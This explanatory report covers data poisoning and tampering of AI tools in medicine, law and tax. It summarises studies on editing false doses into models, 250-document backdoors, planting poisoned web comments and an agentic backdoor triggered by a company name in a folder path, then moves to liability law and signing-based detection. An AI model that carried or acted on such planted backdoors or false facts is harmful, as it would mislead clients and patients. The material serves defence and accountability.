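In a toy example, the result is a single number, the maximum daily dose of a drug in grams. Each key has two numbers, and W = (2, 4). To raise the maximum dose of drug A from 4 to 8 grams, the attacker changes W to (5.2, 6.4).

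| Question about | Key | Dose before | Dose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.0 g | 8.0 g |
| Drug A, in different words | (0.75, 0.66) | 4.1 g | 8.1 g |
| Drug B, unrelated to A | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 g | 2.0 g |
| Drug C, similar to A | (0, 1) | 4.0 g | 6.4 g |

Rewording the question does not bring back the right dose, and a test on drug B finds nothing wrong. The edit also affects drug C, because drug C's key overlaps with drug A's. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the keys for different facts can overlap less, but Han and colleagues still saw some spillover. After they taught a model that aspirin treats cancer, it brought up cancer-related subjects more often.

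Researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical statements by editing them into a model. After an edit, the model was much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. Its general ability to predict text did not change. The false claims also persisted through a conversation on other subjects. The edits implanted the false statements more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements, and changed other answers less.

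The effect on exam questions was weaker. When the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 1,048 false statements, each aimed at a question from the US medical licensing exam, only 36% of its answers changed. A benchmark could also reveal an attack this broad, but it would not reveal a change to a single dose.

The attacker needs access to the model's parameters, so this is mainly a danger for models that anyone can download, alter and upload again. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its creators edited an open model and posted it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to show how others might use it without knowing it had been altered.

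### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker might need very few documents to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters for the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare keyword, then a string of random word fragments. These documents were meant to train the models to write gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

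The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, about a sixth of the smallest share that Alber and colleagues tested.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which a doctor would not act on. To mislead a doctor, a model would have to state a specific falsehood fluently and fit it to each patient's case, and training it to do that may require more documents or different ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them.

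*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* concludes more broadly that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can put a backdoor in health care AI, whatever the size of the dataset. It gives the hypothetical example of a radiology tool that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider added 250 altered images to a million. The experiment by Souly and colleagues gives this example little support, since they worked with text and their models produced nonsense, which people would notice much sooner than a missed tumour.

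### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 tested this for other kinds of poisoning, and their results differed.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, began with how an outsider could get text into the data at all. They considered comments posted under web pages and estimated the chance that one would reach a training set:

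P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would yield a poisoned document. An attacker who wanted 250 such documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter.

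They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When such text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an untouched model. Fine-tuning on clean examples shrank the gap from 19 points to 2.6, and it removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

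The other study found the opposite pattern. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that operate a computer by typing commands. It was meant to make them download and run the attacker's program when a folder path contained a particular company's name. Many of the poisoned documents stated this rule in ordinary prose, like technical notes. After three stages of clean training, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

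Those percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Even that rate is serious, because an office assistant may process the same folder hundreds of times. The poisoned models did as well as untouched ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

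The difference between the two studies may come from the trigger. Clean examples of helpful conversation can correct a model's general preference for Boeing, but they are unlikely to contain a rare combination of folder names, so they don't correct what the model learned about it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models also retain such rare associations better. A company's name is a practical trigger because it appears constantly in the company's own files but rarely in anyone else's tests.

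| Study | What the false material taught | Trigger | After later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | None | Further training on instructions did not help |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Rare keyword | Not tested through full fine-tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | None | Most of the effect disappeared |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | Company name in a folder path | Remained, most strongly in the largest model |

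A law firm or hospital would have most reason to fear false professional advice that is hidden behind a trigger and survives attempts to remove it, but none of the four studies planted such advice and tested whether it survived. The results for false claims without a trigger conflict, since Alber and colleagues could not train them away, while most of the company preferences faded.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

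A model can learn a false fact without using it consistently. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether false facts trained into a model affect decisions based on its answers. They trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a game, a program with fixed rules then used a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities to pick the capital from eight cards. The program picked the false capital in only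 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true capitals.

Those figures understate the damage to the decisions, because confused answers could also lead the program to a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one. Accuracy in the game fell 26 points for Google's Gemma 2, from 88% to 62%, while picks of the false capital rose by only about 10 points. In medicine, similar confusion could lead to a treatment that neither the guidelines nor the attacker recommended, and an investigator looking for the attacker's preferred drug would miss these cases.

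Some models also gave the correct capital when asked directly but still contributed to wrong decisions. In one small model trained on fewer false statements, 26 of the 63 games where a correct choice had changed to the false capital involved facts that had passed the direct test. Asking a medical model for a drug's maximum dose is therefore a useful test but not sufficient. The hospital also has to check what the model recommends for a patient already taking that drug.

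A model trained on real misinformation can repeat the general claim without the details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It often did so without the false number, so a checker that searched only for the number would have missed those answers.

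### Closed models and stolen passwords

Many firms rent a closed model, which stays on the vendor's computers, so nobody can give them an altered copy. To poison the model, an attacker would have to get past the vendor's filters, wait months for the next model and hope the effect survived fine-tuning. The attacker would also be altering a product used by millions to influence one firm's clients. With a stolen password, however, an attacker may be able to rewrite the firm's system prompt or research library the same afternoon.

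This is a good argument for putting access controls first. The medical article *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly considers prompt injection often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or take actions. The incidents support this too. People with access changed Two Sigma's parameters and Grok's instructions, and litigants have hidden text in real filings, whereas nearly everything known about poisoned models comes from laboratories. However, some real cases of poisoning, like some of prompt injection, may have gone unnoticed.

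The argument is weaker for a firm that adapts a closed model to its own work. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included poisoned examples. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning data made the newer GPT-4.1 mini mention a chosen subject, the UK, in 44% of test answers, compared with 0% for a control. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on purchased examples or on files collected by a contractor takes on this risk even if the vendor's original model is clean.

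Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run open models on their own computers, so that patients' records stay on site. The hospital then depends on whoever last modified the file it downloaded. A digital signature can show that the file is the one its publisher approved, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data. Goh and colleagues advise buyers to ask suppliers where the original model came from and what anyone has changed since, which takes little effort and rules out suppliers who don't know.

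Shared suppliers also increase the harm from a single successful attack. Suppose two advisers each give wrong advice 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. A client who consults both would get the same wrong answer at most once in 2,500 cases. If both advisers rely on the same altered model, they could both be wrong in every case the attacker targeted, and their agreement would make the client more confident in the wrong answer.

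### LiteLLM: a compromised software package

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI models from different suppliers. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) records that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 stole login credentials and gave the attackers hidden access to computers. Security specialists also call this access a backdoor, but it is different from the hidden behaviour that Hu and colleagues trained into their models.

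The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got in with a password or similar credential belonging to LiteLLM's maintainer. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*, they had obtained it by attacking Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. The malicious versions were available for a little over five hours, which would mean about 760,000 downloads at LiteLLM's usual rate of 3.4 million a day. The number of affected computers was probably much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many request an older version.

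There is no report that the malicious code altered any model's answers. A warning sent to a security mailing list the next day, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), likewise mentions only stolen credentials and the backdoor. The theft could still have led to altered advice later. A package like LiteLLM passes questions to the model and answers back to the user, so attackers who control it could change either without touching the model's parameters, system prompt or research library. They could also use stolen credentials to get into a firm's other systems and make changes there, which replacing the passwords would not undo.

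The incident supports the sceptics on one point, since the attackers used stolen credentials, not poisoned training data. But the first ones stolen belonged to a software maintainer whom most affected firms had probably never heard of, and stronger passwords at those firms would not have kept the malicious versions out. A firm could have avoided them by installing only versions it had already approved, instead of the newest release.

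## Who answers for advice from an altered tool

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password, like those taken in the LiteLLM attack, to get into an English tax firm's research library. A tax relief for workshop equipment, invented for this example, has expired. The intruder falsely writes in the firm's note on the relief that Parliament extended it for a year, so the firm's AI assistant treats it as valid. Over the next two months, the firm files returns claiming the relief for 40 self-employed clients. Each client pays £6,000 too little tax, and an accountant notices the error six months later.

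English courts have decided few cases on liability for AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts, thinks existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement, which the UKJT published in July 2026, isn't binding, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The statement is relevant to the firm and its software vendor because, unlike the intruder, neither meant to do harm.

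### The tax, the interest and the penalties

The clients owe the tax, because they were never entitled to the relief, and they owe interest for paying it late. Under Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007, HMRC can also charge a penalty of up to 30% of the unpaid tax if a return is wrong through carelessness, but no penalty if everyone involved took reasonable care. A client is normally liable for the penalty even if the accountant was the careless one, but can avoid it by showing that they took reasonable care themselves. Most of the 40 clients could probably do so if they chose a competent firm and gave it complete records.

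| | Each client | All 40 | Can the clients recover it from the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid tax | £6,000 | £240,000 | Usually not, because they always owed it |
| Interest, at an assumed 8% a year for six months | £240 | £9,600 | Yes if the firm was negligent, less anything they earned on the money |
| Penalties | £0 to £1,800 | £0 to £72,000 | Yes if the firm was negligent |
| Fees for correcting the returns | £500 | £20,000 | Yes if the firm was negligent |

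The clients' loss is therefore about £29,600 without penalties and £101,600 with the maximum penalties. A client who spent £30,000 on a machine only because the accountant promised the relief might claim more, arguing that they would have kept the money if the advice had been correct. The firm would reply that the client still has the machine.

Schedule 24 also allows a penalty of 100% of the lost tax against a person who deliberately gives a taxpayer false information, even indirectly, in order to make a return wrong. HMRC could try to use this against the intruder, if they can be found.

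In the United States, the usual penalty for a careless or substantial underpayment of tax is 20%, but taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith have a defence. A paid preparer can owe a separate penalty for each return that takes an unreasonable position. This penalty is $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater, and it also has a reasonable-cause defence.

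### What the accountant should have checked

The firm is liable in negligence if it fell below the standard of a reasonably competent tax adviser and this caused the loss. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's examples of negligent AI use include failing to investigate a tool before using it, test whether it suits the task, understand its limits or keep proper human oversight. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a professional who doesn't understand the tool well enough will struggle to show reasonable care.

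The accountant could have corrected all 40 returns by checking the official legislation once. Unlike the firm's altered library, it shows when the relief ended. English lawyers already have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* traces this duty to the *Ayinde* decision. *Ayinde* concerned lawyers, but a court would probably expect much the same of an accountant who relies on a rule of law.

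In *Cork v Smith*, a recent High Court case, lawyers relied on an insolvency rule that AI had invented. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* notes that the tool had warned them. *AI in practice*, from the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, describes what appears to be the same case and blames the lawyers' professional judgement, not the technology. When the court challenged them, they used the AI again to construct an explanation instead of looking for the mistake. The tax accountant's position is somewhat better because the assistant, unlike the tool in *Cork v Smith*, had been tampered with and gave no warning. But forty claims for a relief that was due to expire should have prompted someone to look up the date.

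The firm might argue that the intruder, not the accountant, caused the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who isn't normally liable when a criminal stabs someone. In the same way, a developer or user of AI may escape liability for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. This argument would help the firm if it had good security and its only alleged mistake was letting the intruder in. It is a weak answer to the complaint that the accountant never checked the law, because that check would have stopped the returns regardless of who wrote the false note.

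The clients would also have to prove cause and effect. The UKJT expects experts to do this partly by running prompts under different conditions. An expert could restore the genuine note and rerun the 40 questions, much as software can trace a wrong answer to a planted sentence. The expert could do this only if the firm had kept the questions, the old note and the version of the model it was using. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* predicts that disputes will depend on such records, including records of why the firm chose the tool and how it checked the output.

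A client's own conduct may reduce the damages. If one of the 40 had received a letter from HMRC announcing the end of the relief and said nothing, a court could find them partly to blame. The same principle could apply between the firm and its vendor. The UKJT's statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, gives the examples of a commercial user who ignores an AI system's warnings or does not step in when errors first appear.

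### Professional rules for lawyers, tax advisers and auditors

Who pays depends on negligence, but a professional body or regulator can discipline an adviser even if no client sues. The SEC, for example, punished Two Sigma for weak controls. The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to explain how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. Its text was still current in October 2026, according to Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*.

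Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. This is sensible for ordinary errors, which should occur at roughly the same rate later, but less safe against tampering. If the lawyer tests the tool in January and an intruder alters it in March, the January result does not apply to the altered tool. The lawyer therefore needs some reason to believe that nobody has altered the tool since the test.

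US tax practitioners must follow Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service. Section 10.22 requires them to use due diligence in preparing returns and in checking that what they tell clients is correct. It presumes that a practitioner who relied on another person's work was diligent if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An accountant in the 40-client case could use this presumption if a junior colleague had misread the law. An AI assistant is not a person, so the accountant would have to argue that its answer was the vendor's work, or prove diligence without the presumption.

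In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. It gives the example of a tool that picks out unusual journal entries and explains what auditors should document about such tools. The FRC also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, and found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Approval before use resembles the lawyer's January test. Without later monitoring, a firm might not notice that an altered tool had stopped flagging payments to one supplier.

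The FRC's guidance does not transfer responsibility for the audit opinion to the software. Auditors may also be negligent if they don't use AI. Mills & Reeve report that the UKJT gives the example of an auditor who fails to use it to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions.

### Who has to be told

The firm should tell the 40 clients promptly, because delay can lead to a penalty that wouldn't otherwise apply. Under Schedule 24, an innocent mistake counts as careless if the taxpayer later discovers it and doesn't take reasonable steps to inform HMRC. The clients can usually amend their returns within 12 months of the filing deadline. The firm generally needs a client's permission to tell HMRC, since the client's affairs are confidential. Under the UK profession's conduct rules, the firm should stop acting for a client who refuses to correct the return.

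Section 10.21 of Circular 230 similarly requires US practitioners to tell a client about an error and its consequences. For lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 483 (2018) covers cyber incidents that expose confidential information or significantly impair a lawyer's ability to do the client's work. Serious tampering with a research tool could be an incident of the second kind even if the intruder never saw a client's file.

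Data protection law may also require a report. The UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) define a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An intruder can therefore cause a breach by altering personal data without stealing any. But the law protects information about people, and the false note in the firm's library is about a tax relief, so the note alone may not have to be reported.

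| What happened | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| The intruder changed the note and could not reach client files | The change to the note alone probably is not |
| The false note led the assistant to mark clients as eligible in their files | Arguably, because the intrusion led to false personal data |
| The intruder changed the clients' files directly | Yes, through unlawful alteration |
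| The intruder opened the files but changed and copied nothing | Yes, through unauthorised access |

The second row is closest to the 40-client case. The firm could argue that its assistant added wrong entries rather than altering existing ones, but a regulator might not accept the distinction, since the clients' files were accurate until the intrusion.

The firm must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and weekends count. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Financial loss is one of the risks the law covers, so 40 unexpected tax bills are hard to dismiss. A vendor that holds the data for the firm must report a breach to the firm without undue delay.

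In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting the EU's notification duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Many US state laws require notice only when someone obtains or gains access to personal information, so an alteration alone may not trigger them.

### What the EU AI Act would require

If the firm were in France, its clients might expect the EU AI Act to help. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The provider, normally the vendor, is responsible for building a system that complies.

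Article 15(5), as activeMind.legal reproduces it, calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate. It names data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components used in training). The intruder in the 40-client case did neither, because the research library is not training data. But the article's general requirement also covers attempts to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A library that can be changed with one stolen password might count as vulnerable, though a vendor would reply that the firm lost the password.

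The vendor would probably never need that argument, because the Act doesn't list tax advice as high-risk. Apart from AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if Annex III lists its intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the category for courts doesn't cover tools for the parties to a case and their lawyers.

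| Tool | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts tax advice | Not listed | |
| Lawyer's tool for preparing court filings | No, under the draft guidelines | |
| Judge's tool for drafting decisions | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No, under the draft guidelines | |
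| Tool that prices a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that requires outside safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

The same legal research assistant could therefore be high-risk when its vendor sells it to judges but not when the vendor sells it to lawyers. Under the draft guidelines, human review also doesn't by itself remove a listed system from the high-risk class.

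General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed assistant has high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them in all its documents. A vendor that advertises one product for recruitment and tax research might then have to meet Article 15, even though a tax firm's use of it is not a listed high-risk use. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

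The dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The duties for Annex III systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore still be using, in 2029, a credit-scoring tool that never had to meet Article 15.

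One duty does apply to an ordinary tax firm in the EU. Under the amended Article 4, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Training accountants to check a tool's answers against sources outside the firm's library would be a sensible way to comply.

### Recovering the money from the vendor

Freshfields reports the UKJT's view that, among businesses that supply and use AI, contracts will usually determine who bears a loss. Penningtons recommends contract terms that guarantee data integrity, allow the customer to audit the vendor or ask for documents, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and state who pays for harm.

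Suppose the tax firm pays its vendor £24,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a flaw in the vendor's software let the intruder in, the firm could recover at most £24,000 of the £29,600, or of the £101,600 if HMRC charged maximum penalties. An English court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, but a limit has a good chance of surviving if two businesses agreed to it and could have insured against the loss. If the intruder used an accountant's password, the firm may recover nothing. The deadline for reporting incidents may protect the firm more than the liability clause, because a warning in the first week could have stopped most of the wrong returns.

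A firm can also ask a court to make another party contribute, but only if that party is liable to the clients for the same damage. The vendor's liability would be difficult to establish here because it has no contract with the 40 clients, and English courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Developers of general-purpose models are even further removed from the clients, and the UKJT considers them less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of their models.

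Product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, is unlikely to help. Mills & Reeve explain that the UK regime covers tangible products, so most chatbots and online services fall outside it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, not for an unexpected tax bill. It could be more useful to a patient injured by an altered diagnostic tool.

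### Whether the insurer will pay

Professional indemnity insurance pays for claims by clients. A separate cyber policy may pay for investigating the intrusion and restoring the library. Indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year and require prompt notice of anything likely to lead to one. They also tend to forbid the firm from admitting liability without the insurer's consent. The firm should therefore contact the insurer on the day it discovers the problem. It should still tell clients that their returns are wrong and how to correct them, which it can do without conceding that it was negligent.

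The insurer may treat the 40 claims as one or as 40. Suppose the policy has an excess of £5,000, meaning the firm pays the first £5,000 of each claim itself. Each client claims £740 without penalties, or £2,540 with maximum penalties, so the insurer pays nothing if the claims are separate. If they count as a single claim, which totals £29,600 without penalties, the insurer pays £24,600.

The result depends on the policy's wording. A clause that combines claims with one original cause would probably apply to the claims arising from the false note. Some policies combine similar mistakes only when they occur in related transactions. In *AIG v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that such transactions must be connected in some way. Purchases of different equipment by forty clients who have never met might fail that test. When losses are large, combining the claims may instead be the problem,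 because a single combined claim may exceed the policy's limit.

### Should a careful professional pay for hidden tampering?

In the case so far, the accountant probably failed to take reasonable care. Suppose instead that the library was accurate and the accountant checked the law, but the intruder altered the filing software so that it displayed the correct return and sent HMRC a different one that claimed the relief. The firm had chosen a reputable product, tested it and followed the vendor's security instructions.

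If nobody was careless, HMRC can't charge the clients a carelessness penalty. The clients still have to pay the £29,600 in interest and correction fees, £740 each, because the firm isn't liable for it under ordinary negligence law. Freshfields quotes the UKJT's phrase for harm without fault in its discussion of product liability: "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

Clients have a reasonable objection to this. They hired an accountant, not a software package, and had no say in which one the firm used. The firm earned money from the tool and could negotiate with the vendor and buy insurance. If the firm has 2,000 clients, covering the loss would cost less than £15 per client. Making the firm pay would also give it a reason to look for better protection than the minimum a court considers reasonable.

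English law already goes this far for some professional services. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to treat patients safely, meaning it can't pass that duty on to a supplier. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in using the tool. Mills & Reeve give the UKJT's example of an NHS trust that can't escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it may claim a contribution from the developer. A tax client normally has this protection only if the firm's contract promises a correct return, not just reasonable care. Patients arguably need more protection than tax clients, because an injury can't be corrected the way a tax return can.

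Professionals can reply that they sell skill and care, not a guarantee against crime. A solicitor who relies on a misprint in a reputable law report has not been negligent, and a hidden change to reputable software is similar. Professionals may also object that they could be liable whether or not they use AI, since the UKJT thinks it could be negligent to refuse to use AI that competent colleagues use. That objection is less persuasive, because paying for a tool's failures can be a cost of using it, like the licence fee. A better objection is that strict liability could deter small firms from using useful tools if insurers refuse to cover losses they can't predict.

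It is also unclear what reasonable care against tampering requires. The lawyer Brian Daly wrote that asset managers' compliance policies did not address data poisoning and that there was no fixed list of policies to adopt, according to Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Bloomberg Law Article on AI “Data Poisoning” Risks* (2025). A firm could therefore do what its competitors do and still be poorly protected. Legal Futures notes that following professional guidance doesn't automatically defeat a claim, because even an accepted practice has to be logical.

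On balance, a rule based on fault seems fair for purely financial advice, provided that the client can find out whether there was fault. That can be hard, because the client has to prove negligence while the firm and its vendor hold the logs, old versions and test results. A court can order the firm to disclose its records, but few people would sue over £740. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since dropped, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. Its disclosure rule would not have covered an ordinary tax assistant. A firm could offer clients more in its own contract by promising to correct, free of charge, any return that its software got wrong, which in this example would cover £500 of each client's £740.

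## Checks that detect an unauthorised change

If a firm promises to correct any tax return its software gets wrong, it first has to discover that someone altered the software. It can check the tool's files or its answers. A file check is exact and can reveal a change before it affects any client, but the firm needs access to the files and an approved version to compare them with. Testing the answers also works on a rented model, but it can easily miss a change that affects few questions.

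### Signing the approved files

Suppose an accounting firm runs an open model on its own computers. Its tool consists of the model's parameters, a system prompt, an index of the firm's documents and the software that connects them. A program can compute a hash of each file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one digit in the system prompt produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

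Hashes alone are weak protection if the firm keeps them beside the files, because an intruder who replaces a file can replace its hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The person who approves a release signs it with a private key. Everyone else can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing AI models. It lists every file in a release with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. A firm could use the same approach for its whole tool:

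1. Someone other than the author reviews the new release, such as a changed system prompt.
2. A program computes the hash of every file and writes the hashes in a list.
3. The reviewer signs the list with the private key.
4. When the tool starts, a separate program computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. It also looks for missing and extra files.
5. That program checks the signature, the signer's identity and whether this is the firm's current release.
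6. If any check fails, the tool does not start, and the program alerts somebody who cannot edit the files.

With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the comparison in step 4 might look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash at start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 8c41 | 8c41 | Unchanged |
| System prompt | 3f9a | c07e | Changed since approval |
| Document index | 51d2 | 51d2 | Unchanged |
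| Search software | e6b8 | e6b8 | Unchanged |
| Extra settings file | None | 90aa | Nobody approved it |

The signer's identity matters because an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, which produces a valid signature. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users to confirm that the signature on the model they downloaded belongs to a particular IBM address. IBM still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its catalogue.

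The release number matters because old signatures remain valid. In July 2025, an update to Grok reactivated discarded instructions. If xAI had signed those instructions when they were current, they would still have passed a check of the signature alone.

If the software fetches its system prompt from a database, as Lilli's appears to do, it should check the prompt's hash at every fetch, not only when the tool starts. Each check takes a fraction of a second. The document index needs a new signed list whenever someone adds a document. The list should cover the index as well as the documents, because an attacker could leave every document intact and change the vectors so that the search no longer finds the right document.

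The private key needs protection too. If the firm keeps it on the computer that runs the tool, an intruder there can use it to approve their own changes. An intruder may also be able to switch off the checking program, so that program should run under a separate administrator's control.

Joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also published, recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance also advises quarantining or discarding data that fails a hash check. NIST is still developing more detailed US controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft from January, covers firms that use or fine-tune predictive AI.

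### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the content may still be wrong, as with a signed model that was trained on poisoned data. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from several allied agencies, warns that hashes and signatures only compare data with its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance also recommends testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards.

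A firm that rents a model over the internet never receives the model's files, so it cannot hash them. It can still sign its own system prompt, documents and software, but it has to trust what the provider says about the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered versioned model names, but none published a way for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one the provider had evaluated for safety.

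The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest method they found. A customer without a copy of the files still relies on Replicate to run the version it names. Signing every answer would be stronger evidence of which version produced it, but Sharif writes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a model version.

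### The chance that a test includes an affected question

Firms can also detect tampering by asking the tool questions with known answers. If tampering affects a share q of questions, each randomly drawn question has a chance of 1 − q of being unaffected. The chance that n questions include at least one affected question is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of questions affected, q | Chance with 200 questions | Chance with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
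|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | About 3,000 |
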